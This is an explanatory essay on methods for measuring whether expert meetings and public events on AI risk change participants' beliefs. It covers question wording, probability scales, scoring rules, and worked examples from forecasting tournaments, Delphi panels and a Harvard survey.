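# Measuring whether expert meetings on AI risk change participants' beliefs

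## What counts as belief change at an expert meeting?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is. The risks they discuss range from fraud and loss of privacy, which already happen, to advanced AI systems that could kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. Researchers, companies and governments hold meetings where people with different views on these risks compare their reasons, and the organisers often report that participants reached a consensus or changed their minds. In principle, anyone can test such a claim by asking participants the same questions before and after the meeting and ruling out other explanations for any difference. The methods for doing this come mostly from social psychology, opinion research and the study of expert forecasting, but they are of little use without a clear definition of what counts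 as changing one's mind.

### The kinds of meeting

At a workshop, invited people meet for a day or more of talks and discussion, often to produce a joint document. In May 2026, for instance, more than 100 people from 13 countries attended a two-day scientific exchange that Singapore organised, and the outcome was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Participants in a Delphi panel don't have to meet. Over several rounds, they answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

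In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probabilities of future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Some tournaments also include debate, as did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

Adversarial collaboration began as a way to settle scientific disputes. Researchers with conflicting theories jointly design a study to test their predictions. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute adapted the idea to AI by pairing people who feared an AI catastrophe with people who doubted one. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes what happened.

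Deliberative forums recruit members of the public, usually by random sampling. The best-known version is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its purpose as finding out what a representative slice of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The participants are not experts, but the format includes before-and-after surveys, and some forums add a control group that only fills in the surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses one forum with such a control group, Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI.

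### Four outcomes that reports merge

Suppose everyone at a workshop signs a closing statement that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some of them may now think a catastrophe is more likely than they did when they arrived. If so, their private belief has changed. A private belief is the answer a person would give if nobody else could see it or link it to them. Organisers cannot observe private beliefs directly, and the nearest practical substitute is a confidential questionnaire.

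A signature shows a person's stated position, which is what they say, vote for or sign where others can see. This can differ from what they privately believe. A sceptic may sign because refusing would be awkward, while a civil servant may be persuaded but keep repeating the ministry's line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes a notice that contributors speak as individuals and do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. The notice presumably makes it easier for someone from OpenAI, Alibaba or a government institute to sign, but it does not stop them wondering how the signature will look at work.

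People can agree on a text without changing their beliefs, because they can change the text instead. Drafters soften a sentence, drop it, or add somebody's favourite item until the objections stop. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) observed that political elites may change their minds about a particular bill, but often because negotiation has altered its details or its context, as when legislators trade votes. The Singapore organisers sent a draft to the steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to collect points of broad agreement. This is a sensible way to write a research agenda, but it may not change anyone's beliefs, since participants may have already agreed on those points. It also doesn't measure beliefs, and the organisers' account of the process includes no survey that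 would.

Press coverage can further obscure whether beliefs changed. When AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice in 2024 and issued a joint statement, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described the gathering as reaching "the most substantive consensus so far". More substantive wording could reflect a shift in the scientists' views, but it could equally reflect better drafting or a group that had grown used to working together.

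People can sincerely support the same text while holding beliefs that have little in common. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) separates agreement about what to do from agreement about values and agreement about what a policy would cause. Two people can both want more money for testing AI systems, one because she expects extinction and the other because he is worried about fraud. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which Christians, Kantians and followers of John Stuart Mill all endorse religious toleration for their own reasons. Waldron worried that these different reasons lead to slightly different kinds of toleration, which diverge exactly when a real dispute makes the principle matter. A joint statement on AI risk seems open to the same problem, since signatories who want more testing may disagree once somebody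 has to choose which tests to fund.

Finally, people can come to understand the other side better without moving towards it. Dryzek and Niemeyer call part of this "meta-consensus", which includes accepting that a belief is credible even if one disputes it. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, both camps could summarise each other's arguments well, yet neither moved substantially towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that many participants who did revise their forecasts did not attribute the change to arguments they had heard during the project.

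Scientists who took part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects describe something similar. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 of them for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said they had updated their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that fit neither description. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem, and one scholar remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These are recollections from projects that were finished or nearly finished, so they probably make the method look better than it is. Still, they show that a yes-or-no question about changed minds is a poor fit for a large share of real cases.

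A participant's number can also change because they had misread the question, which has nothing to do with any of these outcomes. Saeri and colleagues count removing this "artificial disagreement" among the benefits of the Delphi method. It could easily arise in their own survey, which asked separately about AI systems with dangerous capabilities and about people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. They acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could plausibly fall under both. An expert who had counted bioweapons under one heading, then learned that colleagues were counting them under the other, might revise both ratings without changing any belief about bioweapons.

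### Net change, gross change and convergence

There are several ways to summarise the difference between a group's answers before and after a meeting, and they can give opposite impressions. Net change is the shift in the group's average or median. Gross change is the total movement of individuals, including movements that cancel out in the average. Convergence is a fall in the spread of beliefs within a group, or in the gap between two groups.

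Suppose an organiser asks ten people for the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Five say 10% and five say 50%, so the mean is 30%. During the meeting, the two groups might persuade each other completely and swap answers, or all ten people might settle on 30%. The table shows these two outcomes and three others that also leave the mean unchanged. Spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean.

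| What happens | Mean afterwards | Average individual move | Spread afterwards (20 points before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 30% | 0 points | 20 points |
| The halves swap | 30% | 40 points | 20 points |
| All ten move to 30% | 30% | 20 points | 0 points |
| The low five rise to 20%, the high five fall to 40% | 30% | 10 points | 10 points |
| The low five rise to 40%, the high five fall to 20% | 30% | 30 points | 10 points |

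Net change is zero in every row. An organiser who published only the mean would therefore report no change, even for the meeting where every participant switched to the opposite position. If the organiser also published the spread, readers could identify the meeting where all ten agreed, but they still couldn't distinguish the one where everyone switched sides from one that had no effect.

Han, Fishkin and Luskin defend the attention that researchers give to net change in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*. They point out that if as many people move one way as the other, poll results, election results and policy stay the same, however much individuals have gained by working out what they really think. This argument holds for a government that uses a panel's average as its input, but it is weaker for someone who wants to know whether a discussion affected the participants.

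Convergence needs its own measure because a group's estimates can converge whether or not their mean changes. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) defines convergence in a small group as the standard deviation before discussion minus the standard deviation after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible value is 0.5, for a group that starts with half its members at each extreme and ends in perfect agreement. If five people started at 10% and five at 50%, the group would score 0.2 if everyone moved to 30%, and zero if the two halves swapped estimates.

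The spread within a group and the gap between groups can also move in opposite directions. If one of the five people at 10% moves to 50%, the gap between the two camps' averages shrinks from 40 points to 32, while the standard deviation within the low camp rises from 0 to 16 points. The camps would then be closer together on average, but the low camp would be more divided.

Real groups can also differ in how much they converge even when their members' opinions move by similar amounts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing for a group discussion. From the first survey to the last, individual opinions moved by almost the same amount in each condition (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 on the study's scale). But during the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members of a group narrowed most among people who had prepared with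 an AI system that guided their reflection. The two measures cover different stretches of the experiment, so the comparison is loose. Still, the figures for individual movement alone would have given little sign that the type of preparation mattered.

In the last two rows of the table, both meetings end with five people at 20% and five at 40%, but in one everybody has moved halfway to the mean and kept their place in the order, while in the other the worried and the unworried have changed places. Distinguishing such cases is central to the work of Goyal and colleagues, who use Kendall's rank correlation, a statistic that equals 1 when everyone keeps their place in the order and falls as people overtake one another. They read a uniform drift as consistent with conformity, or with the ordinary tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time, and a reshuffle as a sign of real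 reconsideration. Careless answering would also shuffle the order, so they compare their participants with people who took both surveys without deliberating. These analyses require the organiser to match each person's second answer to their first.

### Why the same shift can have two causes

Suppose a participant arrives with an estimate of 10%, hears that several colleagues are at 50%, and moves to 30%. She may have reasoned that they know things she does not, or she may have wanted to avoid looking naive. The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named these two processes informational and normative influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and the terms are still used. Informational influence leads people to accept what they get from someone else "as evidence about reality". That includes arguments and data, but also the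 mere fact that a well-informed person holds an opinion. Normative influence leads people to conform to what others expect, in order to win approval or avoid ridicule.

Deutsch and Gerard added that normative and informational influence usually occur together, though each can occur alone. A person can say things she disbelieves because the group believes them, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent. Deutsch and Gerard's definition of normative influence includes the expectations people have of themselves, so this influence can also keep a person from changing her answer. An expert who has defended an estimate of 10% in print for years may stay at 10% to be consistent, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the arguments failed to persuade her.

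Informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real and lasting change of opinion, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. Purely normative influence need not change private belief at all. The participant writes 30% on the form in both cases, and anonymity does not fully resolve the ambiguity. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, treat shifts in anonymous answers as belief updates but concede that social pressure may have pushed some answers up.

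Luskin and colleagues explain that participants' views can converge through either conformity or weighing the merits, so convergence alone doesn't point to conformity. Social dynamics should narrow the spread of views because people seek approval and avoid disagreement. Weighing the merits can also narrow it if one-sided news and like-minded company had driven people apart beforehand. But if people had clustered near the middle only because they had never thought about the issue, careful discussion should spread them out. Luskin and colleagues were writing about policy attitudes, but the same reasoning applies to probabilities, so a group that leaves a meeting more divided than it arrived may have deliberated well.

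Informational and normative influence are hard to separate on AI risk, because nobody can check the answer to a question about the year 2100. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who doubt their own judgement to be more open to both. They also expected informational influence to weaken when other people seem just as unsure, since there is then no reason to trust their judgement over one's own. They had no data on this second prediction, but if it is right, normative influence could account for much of any change in answers at a meeting of openly uncertain experts.

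### Who needs to know

Organisers have the most immediate use for knowing whether and why participants changed their minds. If the arguments persuaded them, it makes sense to spend more of the next meeting on arguments. If they were following a famous scientist who spoke first, the remedy is to collect everyone's written estimates before anybody speaks. A funder who paid for a meeting to narrow a disagreement needs to know whether it did. New contacts between rival laboratories or a well-drafted research agenda may also be worth the money, but they are separate benefits from narrowing the disagreement.

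Policymakers need to know how much evidence an expert consensus provides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is meant to inform research funding and policy frameworks, and Saeri and colleagues hope that their estimates will help decision-makers allocate limited resources. If ninety of a hundred experts went along with ten confident speakers to avoid an argument, their consensus represents closer to ten judgements than the hundred an official would naturally assume. The same is true if the ninety sincerely deferred because the ten seemed to know more, although in that case they will probably still hold the view a year later.

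## How should beliefs be asked for?

Surveys before and after a meeting measure belief change only if participants answer the same question both times. This is hard to ensure because people can interpret the same words differently after two days of discussion, and because a small change in the form of a question can change their answers a lot. Researchers call it elicitation when they ask people to state their beliefs in a set form, usually as probabilities or ranges.

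### Keeping the question the same

Participants could interpret the question "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe?" in many ways. One may be thinking of a cyberattack that closes hospitals and another of human extinction, and neither can tell whether the question covers the next ten years or the next thousand. A better question would be "What is the probability that, before 2050, AI systems that their operators cannot control will kill at least 100 million people within a single year, if no treaty limits AI development?" This version defines the event, gives a date and states a condition. Without the condition, a participant who left the meeting expecting a treaty might lower her estimate even though her view of the technology had not changed.

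The wording has to stay identical before and after the meeting, even where two versions look interchangeable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts about future milestones in two ways. One version asked for the probability that a milestone would arrive within 10, 25 or 50 years, while the other asked for the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the framing affected the answers to every prediction question. An organiser who used one version before a meeting and the other afterwards could therefore find a change in beliefs that never happened. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent only one of the two versions. It also explained the scale beforehand, for instance that 50% meant the event was as likely as not.

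Any background information in a question is effectively part of its wording too. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, asked experts to forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The question gave the current share as 2%, but a later version of the paper behind that figure implied about 4%. If the institute corrected the figure and asked again, forecasts might rise even if nobody expected faster progress than before.

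Even if the wording stays the same, participants can reinterpret a question during the meeting, for example after learning that colleagues count bioweapons under a different heading. People who evaluate training courses call this response shift. If a participant raises her estimate from 10% to 30% partly because her colleagues define "AI systems that their operators cannot control" more broadly than she did, part of the increase reflects the broader definition rather than a change in her beliefs about the risk.

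Organisers can reduce response shift by defining the terms before the first survey, with a few borderline cases. They can also ask a retrospective question at the end: "Given what you now take the question to mean, what would you have answered before the meeting?" Suppose a participant answered 10% before the meeting and 30% after it, and her retrospective answer is 25%. By her own account, 15 of the 20 points came from reading the question differently and five from changing her mind. But her memory may be unreliable. Someone who enjoyed the meeting may exaggerate how much her view changed, and someone who dislikes looking inconsistent may insist that she thought 30% all along. The retrospective answer can therefore supplement the original one but not replace it.

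### Percentages, odds, bins and points

The simplest format is a blank box for a percentage. It works reasonably well for probabilities between about 5% and 95%, but people rarely use percentages for very unlikely events, and many estimates of extinction risk are below 1%.

The choice of scale greatly affected answers to a public survey that accompanied the XPT. The tournament involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts, according to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey sampled college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When researchers asked 912 of them for percentages, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. This looked unremarkable beside the medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's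 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave respondents from the same sample ten example probabilities, written as odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
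|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Respondents who had just read about lightning and presidents may have inferred that large numbers were appropriate. Showing the same examples as percentages would help separate the two effects. The scale probably matters to some extent, since in other experiments people gave quite different estimates for unlikely hazards depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000".

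*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. If "0.1%" sounds negligible and "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, people who want to say "possible but very unlikely" will write down different probabilities on the two scales. Many of the graduates may have had only a vague feeling like this, with no particular number in mind, in which case neither median is the true one.

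Nobody knows how large the effect would be among experts. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee speaking in a personal capacity expected it to be smaller, because most of the experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. This seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the factor of six between the medians for experts and superforecasters. The institute later listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

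If an organiser uses the same scale before and after a meeting, some of this distortion should cancel out, so the direction of a change is more trustworthy than its size or the estimates themselves. Organisers could also show participants each answer in a second form ("You wrote 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000") and let them correct it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a probability in several formats, and advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Participants might therefore find "10 in 10,000" and "2 in 10,000" easier to compare than "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 5,000".

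Participants can be asked to choose from bins, which are ranges such as "1–10%" or "10–30%". Bins are quick to use, and the Harvard audience survey by Kestin and Soares used them, but they hide some changes and exaggerate others. With a boundary at 30%, someone who moves from 11% to 29% appears not to have changed her mind, while someone who moves from 29% to 31% appears to have done so. The choice of ranges may also suggest which answers are normal. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes an alternative to bins set by researchers. The researcher gives a series of likelihoods, such as 25%, 1% and 0.1%, and the forecaster chooses the outcome, such as a number of deaths, that matches each one.

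Murphy and colleagues use a similar method for quantities. Each expert forecasts a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. She thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below her median. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the panel's typical median was 18% and its typical 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Asking for all three numbers before and after a meeting can show which participants kept the same median but became more or less sure of it.

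Participants can also spread 100 points over a complete list of outcomes. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran tested a version in which the outcomes are intervals that together cover every possible value of an unknown quantity. It reduced and sometimes eliminated overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) found that people described a whole distribution more accurately with a graphical tool than with the standard method of stating numbers. At a meeting on AI risk, the outcomes might be levels of harm, similar to the severity scale in the 272-expert Delphi study. A participant could then move ten points from "extinction" to "many deaths, but recovery", a change that a single question about "catastrophe" would not record.

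How the organiser divides up the outcomes can affect the total. Karger and colleagues warn that people may give a set of outcomes a lower probability than they give its parts in total when asked about each separately. Participants may therefore give catastrophe more points if the list splits it into accidents, misuse, war and loss of control than if it has a single entry, so the list should be the same in both surveys.

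### Measuring changes in small probabilities

A move from 1% to 2% and a move from 50% to 51% are both increases of one percentage point, but the first doubles the probability and the second barely changes it. Log-odds capture this difference. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

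At a probability of 1%, the log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.60, and at 2% they are about −3.89, an increase of 0.70. The log-odds are zero at 50% and 0.04 at 51%. On this scale, the move from 1% to 2% is nearly 18 times as large as the move from 50% to 51%, and about the same size as a move from 50% to 67%.

Log-odds measure how much evidence it should take to change someone's mind. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, a person multiplies her odds of an event by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. A discovery that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming should therefore double everyone's odds, taking one participant from 1% to about 2% and another from 50% to 67%. These changes are equal in log-odds, even though the second is much larger in percentage points.

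Log-odds are less helpful for extremely small probabilities. The log-odds of a zero probability are minus infinity, and several superforecasters in the XPT answered zero to extinction questions. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. A participant who moves from 0% to 1% has shifted by 2.3 in log-odds if the organiser treats 0% as 0.1%, but by 4.6 if the organiser treats it as 0.01%. The organiser should choose the number before seeing the data.

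Very small estimates may also misstate what participants believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's risk calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument implies a one-in-a-billion risk, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is then about one in a million, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. A participant who had overlooked this could raise her estimate a thousandfold, a shift of 6.9 in log-odds, without learning anything about AI. A few such revisions could dominate the average change in log-odds, so organisers do well to publish changes in both percentage points and log-odds, and to use medians as well as means.

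### Giving people a reason to answer honestly

Forecasting tournaments encourage honest answers with proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score. Karger and colleagues calculate it as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

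Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. The table shows how she would score if she honestly reported 10%, rounded it down to zero, or exaggerated it to 30%.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score, given her 10% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

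Since lower scores are better, she does best on average by reporting her true belief. The advantage over reporting zero is small, however, and it shrinks as the event becomes less likely. For this reason, Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks, where the score is ln(f) and higher is better. If two forecasters give an event 1% and 0.01% and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had given the event zero probability would score minus infinity, which no later score could offset.

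Neither scoring rule helps much with a question about 2100, because today's participants will never learn their scores. If the question is about human extinction, a forecaster who cares only about her score should also answer 0%, whatever she believes, because she will be scored only if humanity survives.

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The results arrive within days. If each team expects the other to work hard at finding the right answer, its best strategy is to do the same. But the teams could also do well by colluding, or by all guessing an obvious number such as 1% without thinking about the question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method needs ground rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive.

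The XPT used a related approach, paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put extinction risk by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the most accurate predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

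Another possibility is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Participants with unusually high estimates would then overestimate everyone else's, while those near the middle of the group would predict the others' estimates well without any special insight. Consistent with this, researchers analysing the tournament found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include predictions of others' judgements among five kinds of measure for identifying skilled forecasters, so such predictions may still indicate skill. But they can't show whether a group's view of 2100 is right.

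At a meeting, the safest arrangement is to ask participants for their own beliefs first and then, separately, to ask them to predict the group's median. Organisers can reward the predictions, as long as they make clear that nobody's payment depends on their own belief. If participants thought they would earn more by stating beliefs close to the group's, the payment would make their answers more alike.

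### The LEAP scenario question

Researchers can go wrong when they treat predictions of other people's answers as beliefs about the world, as a November 2025 dispute about LEAP shows. The survey described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult scientific problems. Experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Their average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

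Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win the election. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. But if she reports the most likely result, she will answer 10%, and if she misreads the question as asking for her own belief, she will answer 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, which was more than three pages long with the scenario descriptions.

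The critics also complained that even the slow scenario included substantial progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that the survey had no option for less progress. A LEAP researcher replied that the phrase "best matching" covered futures outside the three descriptions, but agreed that the report should have included that phrase when presenting the results.

The institute asked about the panel because reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Counting the panel's votes lets researchers score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The institute also maintained that the problem had no large effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. By early December it had revised the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the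 question correctly, but researchers still can't tell what each respondent had in mind when answering.

One critic suggested asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking separately how they expected the panel to vote. This would be especially important at a meeting, where participants' forecasts of the vote could change simply because they have gotten to know their colleagues.

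### Is one probability enough?

Some researchers think organisers shouldn't ask for a single probability, however carefully they word the question. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and that one number can't distinguish the two. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have one.

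Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", which is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert can express both by dividing 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6 and N is 2/6, so the probability is 1/3.

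An estimate of 25% can then mean very different things. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 thinks she knows everything relevant and that the remaining uncertainty is chance. An expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also estimates 25%, but she knows almost nothing, and for her a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible. Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the sceptics' estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. It is mathematically possible that both groups saw equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. The study didn't ask the questions needed to find out.

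The distinction could matter for measuring belief change. Suppose the expert who knew almost nothing attends a meeting, learns a lot, and leaves with C = 0.1 and N = 0.3. Her probability is still 25%, so a survey that measured only probability would record no effect, although her ignorance has fallen from 99.6% to 60%.

Defenders of probabilities reply that people can't avoid using them when choosing between precautions. Karger and colleagues recall an unfinished 2013 paper by Tetlock and Taleb, who disagreed over whether making institutions robust to shocks could replace estimating how likely the shocks are. Tetlock thought it couldn't, because protecting against every extreme risk is very expensive and setting priorities requires probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defends probabilities more modestly. It gives numbers mainly because they communicate a best guess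 more clearly than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

Lohn's method also has difficulties, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts may find it as hard to quantify their ignorance as to estimate a probability, and they have had less practice at quantifying ignorance. Different rules for combining their answers can give different results. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign the remainder to safety. One standard rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2% each, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If they assign the remainder to ignorance instead, Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%.

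The two sides differ little in practice, because Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, one on how strong the evidence is for the outcome and one on how strong it is against. A meeting's organisers could do the same, with the probability as the main measure. They would need to explain the extra questions before the first survey. Otherwise, participants who only came to understand the difference between Belief and probability during the meeting would answer differently afterwards even if their views on AI risk had not changed.

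## How can the effect of a meeting be separated from other causes?

Participants may answer the same well-worded question differently after a meeting for reasons other than the meeting itself. They may have seen the news, answered carelessly the first time, or given the answer the organisers seemed to want. The Harvard book event that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 is useful for examining these possibilities because they published enough numbers for readers to check their conclusions.

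### One evening at Harvard

About 180 people came to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

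In an anonymous poll before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. There were 129 responses before the event and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A median of ranges can only move by whole ranges, so this shift could reflect a change of much less than 20 points. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The people who moved up were mostly those who said they had known less about the subject.

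| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the topic and also moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they call the evidence weak because only two experts moved.

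Another problem is that only the second survey included the question about familiarity. Participants who left unconvinced may have been more willing to call themselves experts, while those who were surprised by the talk may have realised how little they had known. Either reaction would help produce the pattern in the table. Asking about familiarity before the event would have ruled this out.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

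Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. A likelihood ratio shows how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here, the first hypothesis is that each person who changed her answer had a 29/35 chance of moving up, which is the share that actually did. The second is that up and down were equally likely. The ratio is:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

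This calculation favors the first hypothesis a little, because it estimates the chance of moving up from the same data used to test the hypothesis. A stricter version treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible in advance and averages over them. The ratio then falls to about 588 to 1, which is still strong evidence that people who changed their answers tended to move up.

But the ratio doesn't show why people moved. It would still be 3,734 to 1 if a news alert had caused 29 people to move up and six to move down, or if all 29 had wanted to please the speaker. Finding out whether the arguments persuaded people requires comparing persuasion with these other explanations, and all of them, including persuasion, predict mostly upward movement.

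### Does rising confidence show that people updated?

Kestin and Soares argue that the changes were real, citing participants' confidence in their estimates. Participants rated this confidence on a five-point scale, and the mean rose from 2.72 to 3.02. People whose probabilities went up also tended to become more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that participants had gained clarity, as one would expect if they had updated their beliefs.

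The other explanations predict much the same correlation. A participant who wanted to agree with the speaker could choose both a higher probability and a higher confidence rating. The correlation could also arise because newcomers had the largest increases in both, perhaps for separate reasons. Confidence rose even among people whose probabilities stayed the same, so something other than a revised estimate apparently increased it.

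Real updating can also make people less confident. Suppose a participant arrives certain that the risk is below 5%, hears an argument she can't answer, and leaves with an estimate of 30% that she is unsure about. She has probably thought hard about the question, yet she would weaken the correlation. It would be more informative to ask participants which argument changed their minds, then check whether they also changed their answers to other questions that argument bears on.

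### Outside events

The two Harvard surveys were a little over an hour apart, so outside events probably don't explain the shift. Outside events are a much bigger problem for tournaments and projects that last for months, because experts' views of AI can change a good deal in that time without any meeting.

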